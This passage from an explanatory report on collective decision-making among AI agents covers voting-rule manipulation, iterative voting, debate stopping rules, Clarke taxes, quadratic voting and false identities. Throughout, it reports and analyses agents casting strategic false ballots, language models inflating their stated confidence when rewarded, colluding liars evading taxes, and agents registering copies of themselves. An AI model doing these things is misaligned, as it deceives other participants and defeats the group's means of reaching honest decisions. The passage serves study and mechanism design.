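The study also casts doubt on whether worst-case hardness predicts practical difficulty. Manipulating Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes options with below-average Borda scores, is NP-hard when the number of options can grow. The networks still learned to exploit it under two of the three ways of generating preferences, although they fell further behind the ideal manipulator as the number of options rose from three to six.

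Withholding information made more difference than computational hardness did, but only if the group withheld the right information. With six options, knowing the count of first-place votes barely helped a liar except under plurality. Knowing the pairwise winners was enough to profit from lying under all eight rules when preferences were random, and adding the margins helped much only against Borda's and Black's rules. A group that publishes pairwise results from a trial vote therefore gives a potential liar most of the information it needs. Sealed ballots avoid this, though agents may still be able to predict the results from a log of earlier decisions.

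Current agents could probably do better than these networks. Each network had to learn the task from examples, while an agent that can run code could generate thousands of elections that fit what it knows and test each possible ballot on all of them. Holliday and colleagues note that this is practical when the agent knows only how the options rank by first-place votes. It is harder when the agent knows exact margins, because few random elections match them.

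### Tests on language models

To profit from a lie, a language-model agent has to notice that lying might help, choose to look for a useful lie, and work it out correctly. The matching experiment by Hoshino and colleagues, described in the previous section, suggests that the visibility of the lie matters. Many agents misreported under the Boston procedure, where the useful lie is easy to see. Lying can also help under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, a version of deferred acceptance that removes certain applications that only hinder other applicants, but the benefit depends on a long chain of offers and rejections.

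Under the adjusted procedure, agents told the truth more often than human subjects did. Their truth-telling rate was sometimes at least as high as it was under top trading cycles, where an agent can never gain by lying. These agents may therefore report fairly honestly under a rule that is manipulable in theory, if its profitable lies are hard to find. The experiment can't establish whether the honest agents looked for a profitable lie and failed to find one, or never looked. This matters because an owner can always instruct an agent to look.

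Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed their June 2026 benchmark to separate a language model's willingness to lie from its ability to find a profitable lie. It consists of 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five options, under plurality, Borda's rule, approval, instant runoff or Copeland's rule. The benchmark gives the model its own true ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. A scoring program then tries every ballot the model could have submitted, at most 120 rankings or 32 approval sets, to identify every lie that would have worked. A profitable lie exists in half of the elections.

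The benchmark scores several kinds of behaviour separately. A model succeeds if its ballot produces a winner it prefers to the one an honest ballot would have produced, and a further score shows whether it got the best winner possible. A near miss is a false ballot that gains nothing when a different false ballot would have helped. A needless lie is a false ballot in an election where no lie could help. Each election comes with four alternative instructions: to vote sincerely, to get the best possible winner, to remember that honest voting is important, or to act as an expert in social choice. If a model lies successfully only when told to get the best possible winner, it has the ability but doesn't use it unprompted.

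Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have published no results for language models, only baselines to compare them with. A voter that picks a valid ballot at random has these success rates when a profitable lie exists:

| Rule | Random ballot succeeds |
|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 29.9% |
| Plurality | 26.9% |
| Copeland | 21.7% |
| Approval | 18.7% |
| Borda | 12.8% |

Random ballots work most often under instant runoff and least often under Borda's rule, which is nearly the reverse of the pattern for Holliday and colleagues' networks. The two results are compatible. In a manipulable election under instant runoff, many false ballots may work, but it is hard to tell in advance which ones. Fewer work under Borda's rule, but they follow the simple principle of ranking the strongest rival last. A model that succeeds 30% of the time under instant runoff would be doing no better than one that submits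 random ballots.

Across all five rules, random ballots succeed in 22% of the elections where a lie can help and are near misses in 71%. Where no lie can help, they are needless lies in 93% of elections. On average, they improve the winner by only 0.05 places in the voter's ranking, compared with 1.26 places for the best possible ballot, because many random lies make the result worse. A model that lies carelessly could therefore succeed fairly often while barely improving the average result for its owner.

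The planned test may underestimate capable agents. It limits each reply to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), which leaves little room to work through a count. An agent with a programming tool could try all 120 ballots, as the scoring program does, in a fraction of a second. A small group whose members can see or predict one another's ballots should assume that any agent with such a tool will find a profitable lie if one exists and the agent's owner asks for it.

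## Agents that change their votes in response to one another

When ballots are visible, agents may respond to another agent's lie by changing their own ballots. In iterative voting, every agent can see all the ballots, and one agent at a time may replace its own. A best response is a ballot that gets the agent the best result it can reach while the other ballots stay the same. The process stops when no agent can gain by switching, which is called a Nash equilibrium. Online scheduling polls such as Doodle work roughly this way.

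Under plurality, the patch (A) starts with 4 votes, the new module (C) with 3 and the reorganisation (B) with 2. Only B's two supporters can gain by switching. As shown earlier, if one of them switches to C, C ties with A and wins the tie-break. The process then ends because no agent can gain by changing its vote. C's three supporters have their favourite, and the agent that switched would make A, its last choice, win again if it returned to B. A's four supporters like C least, but they all vote for A already, and if one of them switched to B, B would have only 2 votes.

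Six of the nine agents still prefer B to C. If two of A's supporters moved to B, the agent that had switched could return to B, which would then win by 4 votes to 3 and 2. But the first supporter to move would not change the outcome alone, so agents that consider only the immediate result have no reason to go first.

### Why plurality settles

Meir, Polukarov and colleagues (2010) proved in *Convergence to Equilibria in Plurality Voting* that agents voting under plurality always stop changing their votes eventually if they move one at a time, have one vote each and make only best responses, and if ties are broken by a fixed order. A best response here means voting for the agent's favourite among the options that its single switch could make the winner. The starting ballots need not be honest.

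The proof is simplest when they are. Suppose an agent leaves a losing option X for Y, and Y overtakes the current winner W. W keeps its votes, Y now has at least as many, and X has one fewer than before. X was behind W, so it now needs at least two more votes to catch up. The next switch can add only one vote to X and can take a vote from only one of Y and W, so it can't make X win. At least two options will always have W's old total or more, so the same reasoning applies after every later switch. No best response therefore ever goes to X again. An agent also never switches to its last choice. With three plans, each agent therefore switches at most once, and the nine agents stop after at most nine switches.

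If the first ballots are dishonest, an agent may also switch its vote from the current winner to an option it likes better. With m options, it can do this at most m − 1 times in a row, so the process still ends.

If the agents all start by voting honestly, the final winner must be the original winner, an option tied with it, or an option one vote behind it. This protects the group from very unpopular plans, but B, which started two votes behind, could never have won.

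Whether the voting settles depends on the conditions. Meir and colleagues give examples of endless cycles when agents have unequal weights, or when an agent may stop voting for the current winner just to make it lose. A mild preference for honesty can also cause cycles, even with only two agents, if agents return to their honest ballots whenever their votes make no difference. If the group breaks ties at random, the process is certain to end only if the agents start with their honest ballots. Lev and Rosenschein (2012), in *Convergence of Iterative Voting*, show that a tie-breaking rule that doesn't follow one fixed order can also cause cycles.

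Another problem is that agents may never settle if they switch votes simultaneously. Suppose C has two fixed votes and loses all ties, while one other agent votes for A and another for B. Both like C least, and each sees that it could defeat C by joining the other. They both switch, so they are still divided, and they swap again in the next round. Simultaneous moves cause no such trouble in the nine-agent vote. If both of B's supporters move to C, C wins by 5 to 4 and nobody switches again.

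Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Trembling toward Duverger*, studied voters who all revise their ballots at once after a poll. Each voter assumes a tiny chance that any other will change its ballot, so it votes as if its own ballot might matter. With three options and honest first ballots, one revision is enough for every voter to back whichever of the two leaders it prefers, provided the runner-up leads the third option by at least two votes, or by one vote when the gap between the top two is even. The nine agents' totals of 4, 3 and 2 meet neither condition. Such near-ties become rare in large electorates with random preferences, but a group of just 21 voters who start with honest ballots can enter a cycle that repeats every six rounds.

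### A cycle under Borda's rule

*Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (2024) reports that plurality and veto (in which each agent votes against one option) are the only scoring rules under which agents are guaranteed to eventually stop changing their votes. In *Convergence and Quality of Iterative Voting Under Non-Scoring Rules*, Koolyk, Strangway and colleagues (2017) examined the major non-scoring rules and found that none guarantees this under best responses.

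*Best Reply Dynamics for Scoring Rules* (Reyhani and Wilson, 2012) gives a small example for Borda's rule. With the plans relabelled to fit the tie-breaking order used here, agent 1's true ranking is C, B, A and agent 2's is B, A, C.

| Move | Agent 1's ballot | Agent 2's ballot | Points for A, B, C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest start | C, B, A | B, A, C | 1, 3, 2 | B |
| Agent 1 switches | C, A, B | B, A, C | 2, 2, 2 | C |
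| Agent 2 switches | C, A, B | A, B, C | 3, 1, 2 | A |
| Agent 1 switches | C, B, A | A, B, C | 2, 2, 2 | C |
| Agent 2 switches | C, B, A | B, A, C | 1, 3, 2 | B |

After four best responses, the agents are back at their honest ballots and the sequence can repeat. No other pair of ballots is stable either. Agent 1 can always elect C, its favourite, by ranking C first and putting last whichever of A and B agent 2 ranks higher. Agent 2 can always prevent this by ranking C last and putting first whichever of A and B agent 1 ranks higher. A different tie-breaking rule would stop this cycle, but Lev and Rosenschein proved that with four options no tie-breaking rule prevents every cycle under Borda's rule.

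In other cases the order of moves decides whether the process ends. Reyhani and Wilson describe four agents whose votes cycle under one order and settle under another, so whoever schedules the moves may have some power over the result.

This cycle of behaviour depends on the agents' true rankings, the voting rule, the tie-breaking order and who may move when. A majority cycle depends only on the rankings, and either kind of cycle can occur without the other. Here both agents prefer B to A and they split evenly on the other two pairs, so there is no majority cycle. Their preferences are even single-peaked when the options are ordered A, B, C. When the nine agents vote by plurality, starting from the ballots that produced the majority cycle earlier, one of B's two supporters switches to C, C wins, and nobody can gain by switching again.

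### Language models that revise their answers

Language-model agents in a debate usually revise their votes because another agent's argument persuades them that a different answer is correct. The theorem for plurality assumes that preferences stay fixed and that agents change their votes one at a time, so it does not guarantee that these agents will settle.

*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answered a maths question 17, 17 and 13. After they exchanged their reasoning, the first agent found an error in its work and changed its answer to 13, which made 13 the majority answer. A vote in the first round would have returned 17, which was wrong. Classical agreement protocols for computers, such as Paxos, make a value permanent once a majority accepts it, but language-model agents that form a majority in one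 round may change their answers in the next.

Their system, Aegean, therefore checks that a majority lasts before accepting its answer. By default, it stops when at least two of three agents give the same answer in two consecutive rounds, with a limit of five rounds. If the majority moves to another answer, the count starts again. In the example, 13 would need to keep its majority for one more round. Aegean also cancels the work of slower agents once enough of the others agree.

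On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accepting the first majority gave 85% accuracy, while waiting for two matching rounds gave about 98%. Waiting for three or four did not improve accuracy further, and the average time rose from 4.8 seconds with one round to 9.7 with four. In a test of five models on olympiad problems, requiring three matching answers gave about 43% accuracy. Requiring four or five was no more accurate and took longer.

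Ruan and colleagues also compared Aegean with a system that waits for every agent in each round and takes a majority vote at the end. With commercial models, Aegean took 8.0 seconds instead of 49.2 on GSM8K, and 199 instead of 544 on the olympiad problems. It reduced output tokens by a factor of 4.4 on GSM8K but only 1.1 on the olympiad problems. Its accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points lower. The time savings come partly from not waiting for slow agents, so they don't measure the benefit of the stability test alone.

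Their proof that answers never get worse assumes that an agent that reads several solutions will produce one at least as good as the best of them. Their data support this only in part. On a set of competition problems, a small Llama model improved from 3% to 54.4% after reading DeepSeek-R1's work, still below the 70% that DeepSeek-R1 itself had scored. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

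Most initial majorities survive debate. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) followed groups of three small models through three rounds of debate. When a group began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) also found that groups rarely overturned a wrong majority. A later section considers how far this reflects conformity.

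### When to stop

The simplest rule is to fix the number of rounds. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) describes two to five as usual. This makes the amount of computation predictable, but easy questions may need only one round and hard ones more than five. Extra rounds can also make the answers worse. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), three copies of a Qwen model debated factual questions, and their most common answer was right 78% of the time after the first round, 30% after the second and 44% after the third. *Voting or Consensus?* found a much milder decline as the number of rounds before the vote rose from one to ten. If the agents are rivals and know which round is last, an agent can also hide its intended vote until the others have no time to respond.

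A stability rule ends the voting once it settles, so the number of rounds varies with the question. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), a simulated jury stops after three consecutive votes in which nobody changes sides. GPT-4o juries took 44 to 64 turns on average, well under the limit of 150. The group has to decide whether the ballots or only the winner must stay the same. When two agents keep swapping between A and B, as in the example of simultaneous moves, C wins every round, so a rule based on the winner would end the voting, but one based on the ballots never would. Under the Borda cycle the winner changes with every move, so even a rule based on the winner needs a time limit. A stable answer can also be wrong, and *From Debate to Decision* (2026) proposes passing uncertain cases to people.

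*Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026) uses entropy to measure how widely the agents' answers are spread. If p is the share of agents giving an answer, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 when all agree. The debate stops when the entropy falls below H(1 − e<sup>−0.14n</sup>), where n is the number of agents and H is the highest possible entropy for the number of options. With four options, three agents must be unanimous for the debate to stop. Seven agents can stop when split 4–3 but not when split 4–2–1, where the leading answer is further ahead. With ten options, seven agents can stop even when split 3–2–2.

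They applied this rule and several others to the same debates. With seven agents and ten options, the entropy rule was the most accurate for the small models, and it generally used fewer tokens than stopping at the first majority. Unanimity did best with five agents and four options, and stopping at the first majority did best on yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. The ranking of the rules is tentative because each dataset had only 100 questions and the significance tests compared the rules with a single agent, not with one another.

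Locking each agent's ballot after one switch guarantees that voting ends, since nine agents can then make at most nine switches. But a lock can stop the process at a bad result. In the Borda example, agent 1 would use its switch to elect C, agent 2 would use its switch to elect A, and the vote would end with A, although both agents prefer B. *Restricted Manipulation in Iterative Voting* (2013) analyses a tighter restriction, under which an agent may only swap the top two options on its honest ballot. The process then ends under every voting rule. In the Borda example, neither agent could gain from such a swap, so B would win at once. When agents are looking for a correct answer, any lock also prevents an agent from correcting an error it finds later.

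A supermajority rule lets the agents decide when to stop. Berdoz and colleagues used a two-thirds rule in their number game. Merely warning the agents that saboteurs might be present lowered the larger model's rate of valid agreement from 75.4% to 59.1%. Actual saboteurs mostly prevented agreement and rarely led the group to an invalid result.

Rival agents can block a decision in the same way. After C takes the lead in the nine-agent vote, five agents prefer it to A, but a two-thirds rule requires six votes to end the voting. A's four supporters can keep the vote open until time runs out, and they will want to if they expect the default outcome to be better for them than C.

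## Taxes that make honest reporting pay

Under the rules described so far, an agent pays nothing to cast a false ballot. If the group can charge its members money, it can make honesty every agent's best policy. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that agents may rank outcomes in any order, and once outcomes include payments, every agent prefers paying less to paying more. The economist Edward Clarke described a suitable charge, now called the Clarke tax, in 1971.

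Each agent reports a numerical value for every option, and the option with the highest total wins. Only a pivotal agent pays, and it pays the amount that the other agents lose because it took part. Suppose the nine companies value the plans as follows, in thousands of dollars:

| Companies | A (patch) | B (reorganise) | C (new module) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one with a launch next week | 40 | 6 | 0 |
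| Three others that favour A, each | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Three that favour C, each | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Two that favour B, each | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 70 | 56 | 42 |

These values fit the original rankings, under which B was the Condorcet winner, but A now wins because one company needs it badly. Without that company, the totals would be $30,000, $50,000 and $42,000, and B would win. The other eight together lose $20,000 by getting A instead of B, so the company pays $20,000 for a change worth $34,000 to it. Nobody else pays, because A would still win if any one of the others stayed away.

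### Why honesty is a dominant strategy

Take one agent, and let O(x) be the total value that the other agents report for option x. Let w be the winner, and let u be the option that would win without this agent. Then:

tax = O(u) − O(w)

If the agent's true value for x is v(x), its payoff after tax is:

v(w) + O(w) − O(u)

The agent can affect w but not O(u), which depends only on the other reports, so it does best when the group chooses the option with the highest v(x) + O(x). The group chooses the option with the highest reported total, and if the agent reports v honestly, that total is v(x) + O(x). Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that no other report can give the agent a better result, whatever the others report and whether or not they are honest.

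Tideman and Tullock (1976) make the same point less formally in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*. Each voter can leave the result as it would be without its vote and pay nothing, or change it and pay the net loss to everyone else. If plan A were worth only 20 to the company with the launch, B would win under honest reports. The company could still get A by reporting 40, but it would pay 20 for a gain of 14.

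### The tax among automated agents

Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991), in *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents*, illustrate the tax with five agents that choose which of three states to bring about. The figures for agent 2 are:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2's values | −36 | 12 | 24 |
| Total without agent 2 | 17 | −22 | 5 |
| Total with all five | −19 | −10 | 29 |

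The group chooses state 3, but it would choose state 1 without agent 2. The others value state 1 at 17 and state 3 at 5, so agent 2 pays 12. Agent 4 is also pivotal. Without it, the totals would be −1, 5 and −4, and state 2 would win, so agent 4 pays 9. The other three agents pay nothing.

After tax, agent 2 keeps 24 − 12 = 12, which equals the amount its presence adds to the highest total, raising it from 17 to 29. *Iterative Vickrey Auctions via Linear Programming* (2025) gives the same equality for the wider family of Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanisms, which includes auctions. In the simplest such auction, the highest bidder wins one item and pays the second-highest bid.

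### Valuing a state in the blocks world

The formula takes the agents' values as given, but a program with a goal has to work out what each state is worth to it. Ephrati and Rosenschein explore this with four blocks, R, G, W and B, on a table with four locations. Agent 1 wants G at location 3 and W at location 2. Agent 2 wants W on G and R on W. Agent 3 wants W at location 3 with B on top. Every move costs 1, and each agent values its goal at the number of moves it would need to achieve that goal alone, which is 2 for agent 1, 3 for agent 2 and 4 for agent 3. The group chooses among six candidate states.

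An agent could give full value to any state that meets its whole goal and zero to all others, but this leaves no room for compromise. State 4 then wins because it meets agent 3's goal, the most valuable one, and agent 3 pays 3. An agent could instead give credit for each part of its goal that a state meets. State 4 wins again, and agent 3 pays 1.5. But partial credit can mislead because State 1 has R on W, which is half of agent 2's goal, yet agent 2 would have to take R off before it could put W on G.

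Ephrati and Rosenschein's third method subtracts the cost of finishing the job. A state's worth is the value of the agent's goal minus the number of moves the agent would still need from there. Agent 3 needs four moves from the starting position but five from state 1, so it values state 1 at −1. The leading candidates come out as follows:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
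| State 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| State 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| State 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| State 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

State 3 wins. It fully meets no agent's goal, but each agent's goal is only one move away. No agent pays a tax, because state 3 would still tie for first place if any one agent left. If one agent's goal must be fully met, the agents can toss a coin to decide who makes the last move.

### Generating the candidates

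A program called a generator produces the six states. It collects every condition in the agents' goals and uses simple axioms, such as that a block can't be in two places, to find the largest sets of conditions that can hold together. Each agent's declared goal therefore holds in at least one candidate state.

Ephrati and Rosenschein argue that agents have no reason to lie to this generator. An agent that adds false conditions to its goal may keep a useful compromise off the list, and one that leaves conditions out may lose the states it wants most. The generator can also safely drop some inferior candidates, such as a state that takes more effort to reach than another and is worth no more to any agent.

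If the generator computed the best state from the declared goals, no vote would be needed, but agents would have a reason to declare false goals. Agent 1 could add two conditions to its goal, G on B and R on W, both of which hold in state 1. The generator would then pick state 1, worth 2 to agent 1, instead of state 3, worth 1, and agent 1 would pay no tax for the lie. In the taxed vote, it could also force state 1 through by exaggerating, but the others value state 1 at −1 and their best alternative at 5, so it would pay a tax of 6 for a state worth 2. The tax discourages lying only at the stage where agents report values, so a designer who moves the decision to an earlier stage loses that protection.

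### The money has to leave the group

If the agents share the tax revenue, each gains by making the others pay. Suppose the three agents in the blocks world divide the revenue equally. Agent 1 can overstate its value for state 1 and understate its value for state 3, reporting 5, 0, −2 and 0 for the first four states. State 2 then wins on a tie-break, and agents 2 and 3 pay 2 each. Agent 1 values state 2 at 0, but its third of the revenue is 1.33, more than the 1 it would have got from state 3.

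So the group must destroy the tax money or give it to outsiders, which leaves its members poorer than they need to be. In the first example, the taxes come to 21 out of a total value of 29. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025) cites general theorems showing that no mechanism can always combine an efficient choice, honest reporting, voluntary participation and a balanced budget.

The waste shrinks in large groups, because one agent seldom changes the result. Tideman and Tullock estimated that if all American citizens voted on the annual federal budget in this way, the taxes would total about $2,000. They also thought a group of more than about 100 voters could share the revenue equally with little distortion. Nine agents are too few to rely on that. Ephrati and Rosenschein suggest dividing a larger society into separate voting groups of agents whose goals involve the same objects, with each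 group paying its taxes to agents outside it. The nine companies could give the money to an unrelated software project, provided none of them benefits from it.

### Sharing the work, and paying in what?

The group has to set each agent's share of the work that follows a vote before the agents report how much they value the result. The simplest way is to make the shares equal. If an agent's share rises with the value it reports, it will report a lower value, even though it may seem fair for the agents who value the result most to do most of the work.

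Basing the shares on the goals agents gave the generator doesn't work either. An agent that can guess the likely outcome can declare a goal far from it, appear to gain little, and so get little work. The agents could vote on combinations of a plan and a division of labour, but the list of options would become very long. If each action takes the same effort whichever agent performs it, all divisions of labour for a given plan would also have the same total effort, and the group would have to pick one arbitrarily.

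Like any method that adds up reported numbers, this one needs a common unit such as dollars, and the agents must also be able to pay in it. Ephrati and Rosenschein suggest that an agent could instead pay its tax by working towards other agents' goals later, which would avoid money but require a record of debts. They leave open how to enforce those debts and whether an agent could escape them by continually joining new voting groups.

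Even with dollars, the proof assumes that a dollar is worth the same to an agent however much it has already paid. Sinn (1986) objects that the tax ignores the payer's budget and could bankrupt the payer. Tideman and Tullock describe a subtler case in which a voter would pay $22 to get B instead of C and $32 to get A instead of B, but only $50 to get A instead of C, because the first payment leaves it poorer. The voter can't express this by reporting one number per option. It could do so by reporting a separate value for each pair, but that could bring back cycles.

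Whoever adds up the reports also learns what every plan is worth to every company, which rival companies may want to hide. Ephrati and Rosenschein later looked for ways to reach the best choice while revealing less, and to count the reports without a central program, in work including *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents* (1993).

### Two liars who pay nothing

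The proof shows that no agent can gain by lying alone, but it doesn't cover agents that lie together, and the tax does little to stop them. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each value X at 10, and agent 3 values Y at 100. If all three report honestly, Y wins by 100 to 20. If agents 1 and 2 instead report 200 each, X wins by 400 to 100. If either of them were removed, X would still win by 200 to 100, so neither is pivotal and neither pays any tax. The group ends up with an option worth 20 instead of one worth 100.

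Each agent's false report protects the other from the tax, but only if both exaggerate enough. If they report 60 each, X wins by 120 to 100, but both are pivotal and each pays 40 for something worth 10 to it. They also have to trust each other. If agent 1 reports 200 and agent 2 honestly reports 10, X wins and agent 1 alone pays 90. Agent 2 gains nothing by breaking the agreement, since it gets X without paying whether it lies as agreed or not, so the agreement is fairly stable. Two agents that run the same code, or whose owners can inspect each other's programs, could keep it easily. Ephrati and Rosenschein list coalitions as an unsolved problem.

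### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting requires less of the agents. They buy votes for the option they prefer, and v votes cost v² credits, so two votes cost 4 credits and ten cost 100. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Quadratic Voting*, propose it for decisions between two options. The credits can represent real money, and the organisers can return the revenue to the participants instead of destroying it.

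Casting v votes costs v² credits, so the v-th vote costs 2v − 1. An agent should keep buying votes as long as the next one costs less than its expected benefit, which is the value of winning multiplied by the chance that one more vote decides the result. Suppose every agent puts that chance at 1 in 5, and credits are in the same unit as values. An agent with 10 at stake expects a benefit of 2 from each vote, so it buys only one, because the second costs 3. An agent with 100 at stake expects a benefit of 20 from each vote and buys ten. Votes are therefore proportional to values, and the side with more at stake wins. If every vote cost the same, an agent that found the first vote worth buying would want as many as it could afford. Lalley and Weyl show that no other cost function makes votes proportional to values in this way.

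The coalition that beat the Clarke tax would do badly here. Agent 3 buys ten votes for Y, so agents 1 and 2 need eleven between them. These cost at least 25 + 36 = 61 credits, while X is worth only 20 to the two of them together. But collusion still lowers the price of votes. Ten votes cost one agent 100 credits, but two agents can buy five each for 50 in total, and ten agents can buy one each for 10. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* calls collusion the method's most worrying disadvantage, and shows that a coalition pays least when its members split their votes evenly. *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) is more optimistic. It uses approximations to estimate that collusion and unusual voter behaviour do little damage in plausible cases, and that other efficient mechanisms are much more fragile.

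The simple argument also assumes that every voter sees the same chance of deciding the result. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, found that this assumption is false when all voters respond optimally to one another, but proved that the outcome still approaches full efficiency as the number of voters grows. Their proof doesn't cover nine agents choosing among three plans, because it applies to large numbers of voters choosing between two options. Quadratic voting also gives an advantage to agents that predict the others well, whereas the Clarke tax requires no predictions.

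Credits must also be worth saving. In *Mixture-of-Models* (Pecerskis and Smirnovs, 2026), language models score one another's answers from a budget of 100 points per round, and each score counts as its square root. Leftover points have no other use, so a model loses nothing by spending them all. The square root then limits how much one model can boost a single answer, but it doesn't reveal how much the decision as a whole matters to that model. This is a minor problem when all the models are trying to find the right answer.

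### Would language-model agents report honestly?

A dominant strategy helps only if agents follow it. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested whether language models do so in second-price auctions with three bidders and values from $0 to $49. Four older models bid too little, by an average of $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B. All four made smaller errors on average in an ascending auction with the same rule for who wins and what they pay, because a bidder only had to decide at each price whether to stay in.

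GPT-5 bid its true value. Claude Sonnet 5 did too under the standard description, but when Zhu and colleagues described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, its average error rose to $8.70. It had often correctly worked out the best bid for a different auction, in which winners pay their own bids. The wording of the rules therefore needs testing with each model that will take part. Checking who wins isn't enough, because in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* the right bidder won all 30 auctions even with the model that, as noted earlier, almost never bid its exact value.

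Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, applied the Clarke charge to agents' reports of their own confidence. A coordinator selects contributions from two of six agents based on how confident each agent says it is. When the agents knew they would be rewarded for being selected, they raised their stated confidence by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their remedy cancels the benefit of being selected, charges each agent for the harm its selection does to the others, and rewards accurate confidence through random audits. Under this remedy, agents with a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report stated confidence within 0.014 of their real confidence on average, compared with 0.325 under a reward for accuracy alone.

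It isn't clear that the Clarke charge contributed much to this result. A simpler version without it came even closer, at 0.007, and produced the ideal selection more often (92.5% against 85.5%), though slightly more of its agents got past the cutoff by exaggerating. Both versions require the platform to know exactly what selection is worth to an agent.

The proof can also fail when the group only approximates the best option. An agent might then gain from a false report that steers the search towards an option that is better for it. For this reason, *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) treats Clarke payments as an ideal, and leaves open whether agents still have an incentive to be honest when values are estimated and optimisation is imperfect.

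*The Deterministic Horizon* goes further and claims that for any payment scheme, some set of prompts makes honesty a losing strategy for a language model, because its preferences change with its prompt. The proof above still holds for any fixed set of values, so the claim can be true only if the agent reports by one set of values and somebody judges the result by another. This is a real danger for an owner whose agent is badly instructed, but it is a reason to write better instructions, not to tell the agent to lie.

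### Payments and rich owners

In some ways, payments suit software agents better than they suit people. As Tideman and Tullock point out, human voters rarely have much reason to study a decision that their vote is unlikely to change. A program can value a hundred plans a day and settle small debts automatically. Under the Clarke tax, it also doesn't need to spend computation predicting its rivals' ballots, which can help owners of weak agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reports early evidence that less capable agents lose predictably when they negotiate with stronger ones, but a weak agent that knows its own values can report them as well as a strong one.

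The means of payment already exist. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems for trade between agents, examines protocols such as AP2 and x402, which authorise payments without establishing whether the work met the agreed terms. A group that used them to collect a Clarke tax would still need its own rules for reporting and counting. Lalley and Weyl write in *Quadratic Voting* that experience suggests the exact scheme is usually impractical, as do the warnings of William Vickrey, who devised the first mechanism of this family in 1961.

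The main objection is that how much an agent will pay depends on its wealth as well as its need. Suppose the new module would put the smallest of the nine companies out of business, but that company can raise only $30,000 to prevent it. The largest company finds the module convenient and would pay $50,000 for it. If the rest are indifferent, the largest company wins and pays $30,000, and both companies have reported honestly. The smallest company gets nothing, because compensation would reward agents for exaggerating their losses. Tideman and Tullock acknowledge that the process could let a group confiscate somebody's property, and they expect voters to want constitutional limits on what it may decide. In *A fair pivotal mechanism for nonpecuniary public goods*, Pivato (2011) proposes giving different weights to voters at different levels of wealth, but the method is meant for large populations.

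*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests giving every user the same amount of a special currency, so that an agent's bids reflect how much its user cares rather than how rich the user is. This works best when agents face many decisions and can save credits for those that matter most to them. But an agent then has to forecast future votes to know what a credit is worth, so it no longer has a simple honest report to make. Destroying the credits that agents pay in tax doesn't fully solve the revenue problem, because a rival with fewer credits is a weaker opponent in later votes, so agents again gain by making one another pay. Equal budgets also give an owner a reason to register more than one agent.

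## False identities, copied agents and voting blocs

Every count so far has assumed a fixed list of nine voters. Suppose a company that wants the new module (C) registers a second copy of its agent as a tenth voter. Under plurality, C and the patch (A) now have 4 votes each, and C wins on the fixed tie-breaking order. A supporter of the reorganisation (B) could get B elected by registering two extra copies. Even the median rule, under which no agent can gain by lying on these ballots, elects A if one of A's supporters registers two extra copies.

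These extra voters are called false identities, or Sybils. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) credits John Douceur with first identifying the attack. A person who wants to vote twice in a national election needs forged papers or a second entry on the register, but a company can copy an agent in seconds, and the copy can open its own account and argue in its own words. It is also unclear what an honest count would be. A company that runs one agent for testing and another for security really does have two agents, but the software doesn't determine whether the company should have two votes.

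### False-name-proof rules

*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) calls a rule false-name-proof if no agent can get a better result by adding copies of its own ballot under other names. A strongly false-name-proof rule also protects against extra ballots that differ from the agent's own. The difference matters under Borda's rule. Suppose plan B has 11 points and plans A and C have 8 each. A company that ranks the plans C, B, A needs three extra copies of its ballot to make C win, but only two extra ballots if they rank the plans C, A, B.

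Bonifacio and Fioravanti combine false-name-proofness with participation, which means that an agent never does worse by voting than by staying away. Suppose a rule meets both conditions and an agent uses a false identity to submit a second copy of its ballot. By false-name-proofness, the agent can't prefer the new result to the old one. By participation, a real agent casting that second ballot couldn't prefer the old result to the new one, and it would have the same preferences as the first agent. Rankings contain no ties, so the two results must be the same. The rule can therefore depend only on which rankings appear, not on how many agents submit each, and it must treat a vote of 100 to 1 like a vote of 1 to 1.

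Such a rule can't also treat all options equally, because it has no impartial way to settle a one-to-one tie. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that, when agents may rank the options in any order, no rule that picks a single winner without using chance can be false-name-proof, satisfy participation and treat all options equally at once.

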